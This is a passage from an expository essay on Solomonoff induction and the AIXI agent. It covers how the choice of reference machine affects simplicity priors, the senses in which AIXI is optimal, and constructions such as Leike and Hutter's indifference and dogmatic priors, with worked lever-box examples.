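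These bounds limit the number of mistakes but not when they occur. Lattimore and Hutter note that this is why they needed a different algorithm for classification, where the learner gets no feedback after training.

### Changing the reference machine

All of these bounds contain K, which depends on the reference machine. The invariance theorem limits that dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that

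K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every *x*

The constant is the length of a translator, a program that lets U run programs written for V. Putting the translator in front of the shortest program for V gives a program for U. Since the same translator works for every *x*, the difference matters little for an object whose shortest program is millions of bits long.

The translator's length can matter a great deal for shorter programs. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits on V and the translator takes 500, the theorem implies only that the hypothesis takes up to 600 bits on U. The bound on mistakes then rises from 100 to 600, and the prior weight may fall by a factor of 2^500.

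Switching machines can also reverse the order of two hypotheses. A rival hypothesis might take 700 bits on V and 300 on U. The truth would then start with 2^600 times the rival's weight on V, while the rival would start with 2^300 times the truth's weight on U. Both machines satisfy the theorem with a constant of 500. Until the data separate the two hypotheses, users of the two machines will make opposite predictions wherever the hypotheses disagree.

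### The case for a context-free prior

Hutter has strongly defended the simplicity prior. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), he calls Kolmogorov complexity a "universal objective measure of complexity", and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says Solomonoff's prior solves the old question of how to choose prior probabilities.

The best argument for this view is that the prior assumes very little. Every computable hypothesis has a weight above zero, so enough data can establish any of them. Someone who believes only that some program generated the data, and has no idea which, can choose the program by coin flips. This yields the simplicity prior, which expresses ignorance about programs instead of ignorance about functions. Lattimore and Hutter accept that this is a bias, but call it a universal one because it doesn't favour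 any particular kind of structure. Two people who choose different machines still differ only by a constant, and their predictions converge with enough data, so on this view the choice of machine is a small piece of context that eventually stops mattering.

### Short in which language?

One objection to weighting problems by simplicity is that "simple" can mean almost anything. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, admit that any prior can be read as a preference for short descriptions in some code. Such a code gives each object a code word whose length is the base-2 logarithm of 1 over its probability, rounded up. For example, if a prior gives the three-bit string 010 a probability of 1/2 and the other seven strings 1/14 each, the code word for 010 can be one bit long and the others four bits each, which makes 010 the simplest string in that code.

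A defender can reply that only universal machines are allowed, and such a code isn't one. But Ebtekar and colleagues also cite a result by Leike and Hutter that universal priors can be arbitrary on sequences of any fixed length. One example uses a machine that reads its program until it meets either a 0 or a thousand 1s in a row. If a 0 comes first, the machine copies the rest of its input to its output. If it reads a thousand 1s, it runs the rest as an ordinary program. The machine is universal, since it can run any ordinary program with 1,000 extra bits. Yet when coin flips supply the input, the output is almost always more coin flips. For roughly the first thousand digits, a predictor based on this machine will therefore weight all sequences almost equally, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, and give each new digit a probability close to 1/2, even if all of them are 0.

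The invariance theorem holds for this machine, with a constant of about 1,000. The constant is finite for any given pair of machines, but no single bound covers all pairs. Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants in their bound to be fairly small on a "natural" machine. That seems reasonable, but the theorem doesn't determine which machines are natural, so someone has to decide.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as critics of Solomonoff induction as a gold standard. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, begins with the choice of machine. He uses the word "grue", coined by Nelson Goodman for things that are either green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next emerald. On a machine with suitable basic operations,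 the grue hypothesis is shorter than the green one. The toy machine becomes "gruesome", in Neth's term, if programs that start with 0 print their next bit twice and then its opposite. The chance of a 1 after two 0s is then 5/6.

Defenders answer that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute these priors, defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth points out that these replies conflict, because computable approximations don't always converge with each other. Defenders who rely on approximations must accept that the choice of language may matter however much data they have, while those who insist on convergence are left with a prior that no human or machine can use.

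A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam helps to explain why. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short version. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, estimates the chance of a 1 as (number of 1s + 1)/(number of digits + 2). If we choose 0 whenever there is a tie, Putnam's method produces 010101…, a simple pattern that Laplace's rule never learns. Suppose a second predictor splits its initial weight equally between Laplace's rule and this one sequence. This predictor is also computable, and on 010101… it soon becomes almost certain of every digit, while Laplace's rule never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2, so the two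 never agree.

So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff induction avoids this limit only because it is incomputable, which weakens the claim that it assumes almost nothing. Sterkenburg considers two ways of defending the claim. One is to say that nature produces only computable sequences, but this is an assumption about the world that he finds hard to evaluate. The other is to say that the mixture does almost as well as any method we could use, but this compares those methods with one we couldn't use.

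As he states it, the convergence theorem holds for a mixture with any positive weights, not just 2^(−K). Infinitely many hypotheses have to share a total weight of at most 1, so nearly all of them must have very small weights, and some must have more weight than others. But the theorem doesn't determine which ones, so it can't justify favoring the simple ones. The weights affect how many mistakes the predictor makes along the way, and lowering the bound on mistakes for one hypothesis raises it for others.

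A defender can accept all this and still treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal, much as physicists treat frictionless surfaces, but there is a different ideal for each machine, and these can disagree while the data are short compared with the translator. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up on absolute simplicity and measuring program length relative to the information a predictor already has. This gives a reason to prefer some machines to others, but it also makes the predictor's starting point an explicit part of the context.

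## AIXI and the senses in which it is optimal

Solomonoff induction only predicts. Its predictions don't affect the next digit, so it never has to choose, for example, between a lever that pays a little and a lever nobody has tried. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to extend the method to agents whose actions affect what happens next. AIXI predicts the results of possible actions with a mixture much like Solomonoff's, and takes the action whose predicted results are best.

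In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says he expects AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program learns or solves problems significantly faster, but he doesn't prove it. The results he and others have proved are narrower, and they use "optimal" in more than one sense.

### How AIXI chooses an action

At step *t* the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. An environment, written ν, assigns a probability to every sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions.

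Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI's class of environments as every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value and never exceed it. Percepts may depend on past actions but not on future ones. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, and we can read the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies. This class includes the two lever boxes and a box that changes its rules after a million pulls.

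The universal mixture ξ combines all these environments into one:

ξ(e₁…e_t | a₁…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e₁…e_t | a₁…a_t)

For each environment ν, we take the probability it assigns to the percepts e₁ to e_t when the agent takes the actions a₁ to a_t. We multiply that probability by the environment's weight w_ν and add up the results. The weight is 2^(−K(ν)), as in Solomonoff induction, so it is positive for every environment.

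The value of a policy π in an environment ν is

V_ν(π) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here γ_t is the discount, the weight of a reward at step *t*, and E is the expected total when π acts in ν. Dividing by the sum of the discounts keeps the value between 0 and 1. A policy that wins every pull on a lever box earned 2 coins in the earlier examples and has a value of 1 on this scale.

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. After a history *h*, it takes the action

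a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) · ξ(e_t…e_m | h, a_t…a_m)

The bracket contains the discounted rewards from now until *m*, the last step the agent plans for. If there is no last step, we let *m* grow without limit. The next factor is the mixture's probability for the percepts that bring those rewards, given the history and the planned actions. Each Σ averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each "max" selects the agent's best action given the percepts it will have seen by then. The "argmax" returns the best first action instead of its value.

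We can work through the formula for two pulls by assuming that boxes A and B are the only environments. As before, the left lever pays in box A and the right one in box B. The weights are 0.7 for box A and 0.3 for box B, and the second pull counts half as much as the first. If the agent pulls left first, it has a 0.7 chance of a coin. Either way, it then knows which box it has and can collect the second reward, worth 1/2 coin. The expected total is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.2 coins. Starting with the right lever gives 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the agent pulls left.

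The same calculation covers learning and exploring, with no separate rule for either. Once the left lever has produced a coin, the history rules out box B, and the probabilities in the formula change accordingly. The agent counts what it could learn from an unfamiliar lever in that lever's favour only to the extent that it expects to use the information.

The definition leaves some choices open. If two actions have the same value, AIXI may take either, so several policies can count as AIXI. The definition also doesn't specify the discounts. Hutter calls the theory parameter-free, but in the same text he describes the agent's planning horizon as the theory's only significant arbitrariness. The weights also depend on the reference machine, and a bad choice of machine can greatly harm the agent's performance. No program can carry out the full calculation, so AIXI is a mathematical ideal.

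### One fact under three names

Now suppose the agent gets only one pull. Pulling left has a value of 1 in box A and 0 in box B, and pulling right has the opposite values. This is a small version of an example Hutter calls HeavenHell, in which the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 at every later step.

Some kinds of optimality are impossible here for any agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) lists eight notions of optimality, and the two most demanding are receiving the highest reward at every step and having the highest possible value in the true environment from the start. An agent that doesn't know which box it has can't be sure of achieving either. Hutter uses HeavenHell to make the same point about AIXI, since any first action is disastrous in some environment.

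AIXI has the highest value in the mixture. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, pulling left has a mixture value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and pulling right has 0.3, so left is optimal. If we swap the weights, right is optimal. With equal weights, both have a value of 0.5.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Shane Legg, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that it maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. They accept that other agents can beat it in particular environments, but add that "no other agent achieves higher expected reward under this prior". AIXI's optimality is therefore relative to the prior. In our example, an agent with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 pulls left, which is the best policy under its prior even though it gets nothing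 in box B.

This result needs no theorem, because AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in the mixture. Hutter discusses this under the heading "optimality by construction" and compares it with the standard Bayesian treatment of slot machines with unknown payout rates, in which one assumes at the start that all payout rates are equally likely and then maximises expected winnings. Many people call the resulting strategy optimal, although other approaches also have good justifications. The comparison seems fair, and it shows how much the claim of optimality depends on the starting assumption.

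AIXI is also "balanced Pareto optimal". Hutter's motivation is that we might gladly accept a small loss in a few environments in return for a large gain in many others. A policy is balanced Pareto optimal if switching to another policy never brings a net gain when we multiply the gain or loss in each environment by that environment's weight. If box A has weight 0.7 and box B has weight 0.3, switching from left to right loses 1 in A and gains 1 in B, for a net change of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

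But 0.4 is also the difference between the two mixture values, 0.7 and 0.3, because adding up the weighted differences in value between two policies gives the same number as adding up each policy's weighted values and then subtracting. A policy is therefore balanced Pareto optimal exactly when no other policy has a higher value in the mixture.

The third name comes from a definition of intelligence. In 2007, Legg and Hutter collected definitions from many fields and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a score, now known as Legg-Hutter intelligence. In Leike's notation it is

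Υ(π) = Σ_ν w_ν · V_ν(π)

This formula multiplies a policy's value in each environment by the environment's weight and adds up the results. The sum is the policy's value in the mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score as long as the test uses the same weights as AIXI. Leike remarks that this is not surprising, given how Legg and Hutter defined the score.

| Sense of "optimal" | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
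|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value in the mixture | Left | Left and right | Right |
| Balanced Pareto optimal | Left | Left and right | Right |
| Highest Legg-Hutter intelligence | Left | Left and right | Right |
| Pareto optimal | Left and right | Left and right | Left and right |

The first three rows all state the same fact, so they don't count as separate achievements. The case for calling AIXI the most intelligent agent therefore rests on whether Υ is a good definition of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues point to Legg and Hutter's argument that many informal notions of intelligence are special cases of Υ. That argument could support the view that intelligence involves success in many environments, but the weights given to those environments need a separate argument.

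Every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1, because the class includes an environment that always gives a reward of 0 and another that always gives a reward of 1. AIXI has the highest score. The policy that minimizes its expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, has the lowest. A low score is as hard to achieve as a high one, since a policy must predict rewards well to avoid them reliably.

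In the one-pull example, policies that don't randomise score either 0.7 or 0.3 (with nothing in between). A policy that pulls left with probability *p* scores 0.3 + 0.4*p*, so randomising fills the gap. The same is true in general, and Leike shows that policies a computer could run come as close as we like to any score in the range, including AIXI's. One way to get close to the top is to store AIXI's responses for the first *k* steps in a table and do anything at all afterwards. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, a table for ten steps gives up less than 0.001 of the score. (Someone would still have to find out what to put in the table.)

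### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality is the only row in the table that doesn't change with the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Both actions in the one-pull example are Pareto optimal, because left does better in box A and right does better in box B.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Because every environment has a weight above zero, such an agent would have a higher value than AIXI in the mixture. That is impossible, since AIXI has the highest value in the mixture. The argument works for any weights above zero.

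Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and it seems a reasonable minimum. It can rule out policies in a small class of environments. If boxes A and B are the only environments and the agent has many pulls, "always left" isn't Pareto optimal, because "left first" matches it in box A and beats it in box B.

However, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which is the class AIXI uses. Even an agent that never does anything meets the condition.

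To see why, we can build an environment where "always left" does better than "left first". The two policies differ only after a failed first pull, when "left first" moves to the right lever, so we use a box that pays nothing on the first pull. If the second pull is on the left, the box pays 1 on that pull and every later one, whatever the agent does afterwards. If the second pull is on the right, it pays 0 forever. With rewards that count half as much at each step, "always left" has a value of 1/2 in this box and "left first" has a value of 0, so "left first" no longer does at least as well as "always left" in every environment.

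The general proof follows the same steps. It assumes, for contradiction, that a challenger does at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in at least one. To do better there, the challenger must at some point choose a different action from the original policy after the same history, and the rewards from that point on must have nonzero weight. We can then construct an environment that returns the percepts of that shared history regardless of the agent's actions, and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action matches the original policy's, and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies receive the same rewards until they diverge. After that, the original policy receives 1 at every step and the challenger receives 0, so the challenger does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

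The proof also requires the new environment to belong to the class. It does, because a program for it only has to store a finite history and a single action, even if no program can compute the original policy. The proof can use a different environment for each challenger. Leike later extended it to policies that randomise, by having the environment reward an action that the original policy takes with a higher probability than the challenger does.

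The environments that keep a policy Pareto optimal can be very artificial. If the shared history contains a thousand random coin tosses, the environment's program needs roughly a thousand bits to store them, so the environment's weight in the mixture is around 2^(−1,000). Pareto optimality doesn't depend on these weights. Even if a rival policy did better than "always left" in every environment anyone will ever meet, "always left" would still be Pareto optimal as long as the rival did worse in one of these artificial environments.

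Pareto optimality can rule out a policy like "always left" only if the class excludes the strange defending environments, as the class of two lever boxes does. But Leike and Hutter point out that the environment in their proof has only finitely many internal states, so the theorem also applies to much smaller classes than AIXI's.

### Predicting the results of its own actions

The remaining positive result is that AIXI learns to estimate accurately how well it will do if it carries on as planned. Leike proves that if the true environment belongs to the class, then with probability 1 the gap between the mixture's estimate of a policy's future value and the true value shrinks towards zero as the agent follows that policy. Hutter had proved a weaker version.

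The theorem doesn't cover actions that AIXI never takes. Suppose we add a third lever to both boxes, which always gives a reward of 0.9, and let the agent pull levers indefinitely. The weights are still 0.7 and 0.3, and each pull still counts half as much as the one before. If the agent tries the left lever, it learns which box it has. In box A it loses no reward, so the policy has a value of 1. In box B it loses the first reward, which leaves a value of 1/2. The mixture value of trying left is therefore 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Always pulling the third lever has a value of 0.9, so the agent does that instead.

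The agent predicts the third lever's rewards perfectly, but that lever gives the same reward in both boxes, so pulling it can't reveal which box the agent has. However many times it pulls that lever, the agent still assigns a 0.7 probability to the left lever giving a reward, when the true probability is either 1 or 0. The agent knows that one of the two untried levers gives a reward of 1 every time, but it doesn't look for that lever because the expected loss from a failed first pull outweighs the expected gain.

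The decision depends on the discount. If each pull counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, a failed first pull loses only a tenth of the total value. Trying left then has a mixture value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the agent explores. Both agents maximise value in the same mixture, but they behave differently because one gives more weight to later rewards.

Hutter showed that the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and wrote that this gives hope that AIXI's actions will also converge to the best ones. He explained that this convergence isn't enough, because comparing actions also requires accurate predictions of what would follow from actions the agent doesn't take.

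Another of Hutter's examples shows why Solomonoff's bound on mistakes doesn't carry over to agents. A lock has about a million combinations, only one of which gives a reward. Specifying the right one takes K bits, where K is about 20. After a wrong guess, a predictor sees the correct digit, but an agent learns only that the combination it tried is wrong. Whatever order an agent tries the combinations in, some lock will open only on its last attempt. The number of failures can be close to a million, or roughly 2^K, whereas the bound for prediction is K. Hutter doesn't count this against AIXI, since no agent without extra information could guarantee anything better.

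### Are the other algorithms equally bad?

The LessWrong commenter took AIXI's optimality to mean only that no algorithm is better over all problems, so many others could be equally bad. Whether this is right depends on which result the commenter meant.

If "optimal" means Pareto optimal, the commenter is right that the word tells us little, and could have made a stronger claim, since every algorithm is Pareto optimal. But "equally bad" is slightly misleading, because two Pareto optimal policies needn't be equally good or bad. Each may do better than the other in some environments, and Pareto optimality doesn't provide a way to weigh those environments against each other. In the one-pull example, left and right are both Pareto optimal even if box A has a weight of 0.99.

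If "optimal" means having the highest value in a fixed mixture, the commenter is wrong. Each policy then has a single score, and no policy scores higher than AIXI. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, right is worse than left. The only other optimal policies are those that tie with AIXI.

Many policies can tie. Some ties come from evenly balanced weights, as when both boxes have a weight of 0.5. Others are trivial and arise because a policy has to specify an action for every history, including histories that its own earlier actions rule out. For example, two policies that both start with the left lever can differ over what to do after starting with the right one without affecting their scores. How common nontrivial ties are depends on the weights, and for an agent with a finite lifetime, some reference machines make all policies tie.

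Defenders of AIXI, including Genewein and colleagues, usually mean that it is optimal in the mixture, so the commenter's reply doesn't answer their strongest claim. A better reply would have been that this claim already includes a context, because the highest value in a mixture depends on a class of environments, a set of weights and a discount. Genewein and colleagues list these among the theory's core assumptions, though they regard the weights as following from first principles. The commenter's view that optimality needs a context is compatible with everything proved about AIXI so far, but the remark about equally bad algorithms is false in the sense that matters most to AIXI's defenders.

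Neither verdict relies on a no-free-lunch theorem, although the commenter brought up AIXI while arguing from those theorems. No-free-lunch theorems are about averages, while the proof that every policy is Pareto optimal requires only one environment in which a given challenger does worse. If all policies have the same average under weights above zero, none can do better than another in one environment without doing worse in some other, so all are Pareto optimal. But all policies can be Pareto optimal without having the same average. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both actions in the one-pull example are Pareto optimal, and their averages are 0.7 and 0.3.

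The no-free-lunch theorem for search requires equal weights, at least for functions that are shuffles of each other. Value in AIXI's mixture is a weighted average over infinitely many environments, which can't all have the same positive weight because the total would be infinite.

AIXI's mixture includes the no-free-lunch average, but this doesn't affect the ranking of policies. In the earlier example with three pulls and 16,384 environments, giving every environment the same weight amounts to tossing a fair coin for each reward. A box that sets each reward by coin toss and ignores the levers has a short program, so it is one of the environments in AIXI's class. Every policy has the same value in this box, so it adds the same amount to every policy's score. The ranking depends entirely on the other environments and their weights.

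## How the reference machine changes what AIXI does

AIXI's weights come from program lengths, so they depend on the reference machine. For a predictor, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Leike and Hutter argue that no such theorem can protect AIXI from a bad choice of machine.

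This is because, as with the combination lock, a predictor sees the outcome whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. A diner who starts out convinced that the fish is poisonous won't learn otherwise by eating the soup, however many times she orders it.

The constant can be large for predictors too. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if the program lengths on two machines differ by at most *c* bits, a hypothesis's weight can change by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for ten bits. But this limit is the same for every environment and doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, whereas an agent's losses have no comparable limit.

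### A machine on which every policy ties

Leike and Hutter's first construction, the indifference prior, is for an agent with a finite lifetime of *m* steps, after which rewards don't count. They start with an ordinary universal machine and build a second one that reads *m* extra bits, called the key here, before each program. At each step, if the next bit of the key is 1, the new machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. If the bit is 0, the machine passes the action on unchanged.

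Coin flips supply the key as well as the program. The environment therefore receives a random action at every step, whatever the agent chose.

When the two lever boxes have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, pulling left without a key wins a coin with probability 0.7. With a key, "left" reaches the box as "left" or "right" equally often, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. Pulling right gives the same result. Winning a coin doesn't help with the second pull, because a new bit of the key applies to it. Over three pulls, with each counting half as much as the one before, every policy earns 0.875 coins on average. This is also the average over the 16,384 environments in the no-free-lunch example, where the rewards are also effectively coin tosses.

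On this machine every policy has the highest value in the mixture, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter admit that the machine is unnatural, as it has no programs shorter than *m* bits. It also has to match the agent's lifetime, because after *m* steps the key runs out and the agent's later actions matter again. They point out that prediction has a similar weakness, since the bound of K mistakes allows all of the first *m* predictions to be wrong if K is greater than *m*.

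### A machine that punishes disobedience

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, also works for agents that live forever. We pick any policy that a program could carry out and call it the dogma. Then we define a threatening environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the dogma, but gives a reward of 0 from the agent's first departure onwards.

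The new mixture gives the threatening environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is any small positive number. Every environment in the class still has positive weight, so this is a universal mixture, and some universal machine produces it.

With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05. The threatening environment's share is 0.5/0.55 = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which leaves about 0.09 for the ordinary mixture. Suppose the left lever pays 0.2 on every pull, the right lever pays 1 on every pull, and the dogma is "always left". After many pulls on the left, the agent expects to go on receiving 0.2. It compares two options:

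- Pulling left is worth 0.2, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture agree about what happens to an obedient agent.
- Pulling right is worth 0 if the threat is real. Otherwise it is worth at most 1, so its expected value is at most 0.09 × 1, or about 0.091 before rounding.

The agent pulls left, and would do so even if the ordinary mixture assigned probability 1 to the right lever paying 1 forever. The same comparison keeps the agent following any dogma, as long as the expected value of following it under the ordinary mixture is more than 0.1. If the left lever paid only 0.05, the agent might try the right one, because it would have little to lose.

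Experience doesn't weaken the threat, because evidence shifts weight between two hypotheses only when they give it different probabilities. Suppose the ordinary mixture gave a probability of 1/8 to the rewards the agent has seen so far. The threatening environment copies the mixture for an obedient agent, so it also gave them 1/8. Multiplying 0.5 and 0.05 by the same 1/8 leaves their ratio at ten to one, even after a million obedient pulls. A single pull on the right lever would settle whether the threat is real, since any reward above 0 would refute it. AIXI's formula already counts the benefit of finding this out, but only as part of the 0.091.

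Leike later reworked the proof so that each environment has its own copy that punishes disobedience. In that version the threat has a weight of exactly 1 − ε, or 0.9 here, so disobeying is worth at most 0.1.

Leike and Hutter apply the construction to sequence prediction, the task for which the simplicity prior has its best guarantees. The agent guesses one bit at a time and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3. With a small enough ε, AIXI follows this policy, even though random guessing would earn 1/2 on average.

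The agent can infer the correct bit of the sequence even from a reward of 0, because there are only two possible bits. But it has no experience of giving an answer that the dogma forbids.

The exception is that AIXI does succeed at this task if it cares only about the next reward. When such an agent expects the dogma's next guess to be wrong, obeying is worth almost nothing to it, so the threat does not deter it. An agent that looks further ahead also stands to lose the rewards from all the later guesses that the dogma would get right. The same kind of prior can keep AIXI pulling any lever, or repeating any loop of actions, that yields some reward on average.

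### What this does to intelligence scores

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to show that AIXI can imitate almost any policy. When each reward counts half as much as the one before, steps after the tenth change an agent's value by less than 0.001. There are only finitely many histories of up to ten steps, and the dogma has positive expected value after each, so we can choose an ε smaller than all these values. AIXI then follows the dogma for ten steps whatever happens, so its value in every environment is within 0.001 of the dogma's.

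The result matters for Legg-Hutter intelligence, which scores a policy by its value in the mixture. We can choose as the dogma a policy that scores close to the minimum on the ordinary machine, such as a table of the first ten responses of a version of AIXI that minimises reward. AIXI on the dogmatic machine then also scores close to the minimum by the ordinary machine's measure, although it has the highest score by the dogmatic machine's.

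The dogma can also be "do nothing". Doing nothing then earns close to the highest score any policy can get on the dogmatic machine, because the threat lowers the scores of other policies. If doing nothing scores 0.3 on the ordinary machine, it still scores about 0.3 on the dogmatic one, because the two mixtures give an idle agent about the same expected rewards. Any other policy that a program could carry out can also score close to the maximum on a machine built for it.

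Another approach keeps AIXI fixed and changes only the test. The test gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where the reward is always 0 if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always 1 otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

Hibbard (2008) had already described a similar attack in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. His machine computes one chosen environment when given the program "1", and it runs an ordinary program only if a long string of zeros comes first. With eleven zeros, all the other environments together have a weight below 0.001. If the chosen environment is lever box A, "always left" scores at least 0.5 and "always right" scores less than 0.001.

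These comparisons judge an agent built for one machine by the standards of another, which a defender of AIXI could reasonably call unfair. But then the phrase "the most intelligent agent" is incomplete until someone names a machine. Leike and Hutter reach this conclusion themselves and describe AIXI as a "relative theory of intelligence". The concession is significant because Hutter had proposed AIXI as universally optimal.

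### Hibbard's finite environments

Hibbard also questions whether a test of intelligence should give short programs more weight. Preferring short programs is Occam's razor when the programs are possible answers, as in Solomonoff induction. But in an intelligence test the programs are the questions. Long programs can be harder questions, and harder questions arguably deserve more weight. The weights of infinitely many environments still have to shrink towards zero in the long run.

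Hibbard therefore replaces universal machines with finite-state machines. Each environment is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the agent's action determine the observation, the reward and the next state. Hibbard sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of states, and gives all machines of the same size equal weight. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The upper limit keeps the number of environments finite, so larger ones can have as much total weight as smaller ones, or more. Agents can also be given more time in larger environments, where there is more to learn.

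But this measure can give every agent the same score. Hibbard proves that this happens when the environments never return to an earlier state during the test, and that the score is then the plain average of the possible rewards.

His proof pairs environments that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. For every environment that gives a reward of 0 there, for example, another gives 1. The agent can't distinguish the two before it reaches that state, and it never returns to use what it learned there. Each reward is therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent does. The 16,384 lever environments are a small case of this, with each series of pulls as a separate state.

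Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets this condition. If some irreversible process is always under way somewhere, the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning exactly to an earlier state. He also cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, which would make it a finite-state machine. So by his argument, our universe belongs to a class over which equal weights make all agents equally intelligent. People can still learn in it because present situations resemble past ones without repeating them exactly, and equal weighting does not account for that resemblance.

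Hibbard thought it would be interesting to find a universal machine on which all agents score almost the same. He saw how to build one if the measure counted each program separately, but Legg and Hutter's measure counts each environment once, however many programs produce it. The indifference prior later produced near-equal scores for agents with a finite lifetime, using a mixture that counts each program.

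He proposes weighting environments by the length of their programs in an ordinary programming language, with upper and lower limits on length. The language would have fixed memory and no recursion, so every environment would be finite. Actions and observations would be numbers. Short programs that do arithmetic usually respond to similar actions in similar ways, which gives an agent something to learn from.

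This avoids the extreme machines. Hibbard says he chose the numbers to make the test environments more like the physical world, where people developed their intuitions about intelligence. But this means his measure includes some of the context that a universal measure was supposed to do without.

### The search for a natural machine

The obvious defence of AIXI is that nobody would choose a machine with a threat built into it. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. The proofs show what AIXI does on some machines, not on a typical one, so a good definition of "natural" could rule out such machines and preserve much of the case for AIXI.

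The most ambitious attempt to find a natural reference machine is Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. He starts with a string of a million random bits. On a sensible machine, the chance that random input produces this string is about 2^(−1,000,000). A bad machine prints the string whenever its input begins with 0, and otherwise drops the first bit and behaves like the sensible machine. The bad machine is also universal, but it produces the string with probability at least 1/2.

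Müller noticed that the bad machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the sensible one, while the sensible machine needs about a million to imitate the bad one. He therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. After reading a few bits, it may respond to the rest of its input exactly as some other machine would, so the bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. With only these two machines, the walk would spend nearly all its time at the sensible one. If the walk among all universal machines settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each, that share could measure how natural the machine is.

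Müller showed that the walk never settles by constructing a chain of universal machines, each of which usually turns into the next. The first reads one bit and returns to an ordinary machine if the bit is 0. The second reads two bits and returns only if both are 0, the third reads three, and so on. The chances of continuing are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so a walk that enters the chain has at least about a 29% chance (the product of these numbers) of never coming back. In the long run, the share of time spent at any particular machine falls to zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces modified copies of itself.

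He also gives a more general reason for the failure. Relabeling every machine's output, for example by exchanging 0s and 1s, doesn't change how easily the machines imitate each other, so 10111 and 01000 must have the same probability. But there are infinitely many ways to relabel strings, and together they would require each string to have the same probability as infinitely many others, which is impossible if the total is 1.

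The method does work for some restricted families of machines. In one family, every machine restarts as a fixed universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. But someone has to choose the string and the fixed machine. Relabelling the whole family's outputs also gives another family that works just as well and can favour different strings.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. He compares the problem to describing the particles in a box of gas, where one person lists positions first and another lists velocities first, and neither order is the true one. He proves failure only for the random walk, and argues that all other attempts fail too. I think the argument is hard to escape, because ruling out bizarre relabellings in favour of simple ones would require a measure of simplicity, and therefore a machine.

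Averaging over all machines doesn't avoid the choice either. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that putting weights on the universal machines and mixing their predictions produces exactly the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. Any choice of weights therefore gives the prior of some single machine. Young's predictor can learn from a collection of sequences which machines to weight more heavily, and its average excess error shrinks to zero as the collection grows. But this result applies to prediction, where the predictor doesn't affect the data it receives.

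### Short translators

A more modest test is to accept a machine only if it is close to some reference machine. Hutter suggested requiring that a short translator on the reference machine can run the new one. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse requirement, so that a machine can't hide a strong bias by making ordinary programs very long. They calculated upper bounds on the translators for their own constructions, and Leike added a third:

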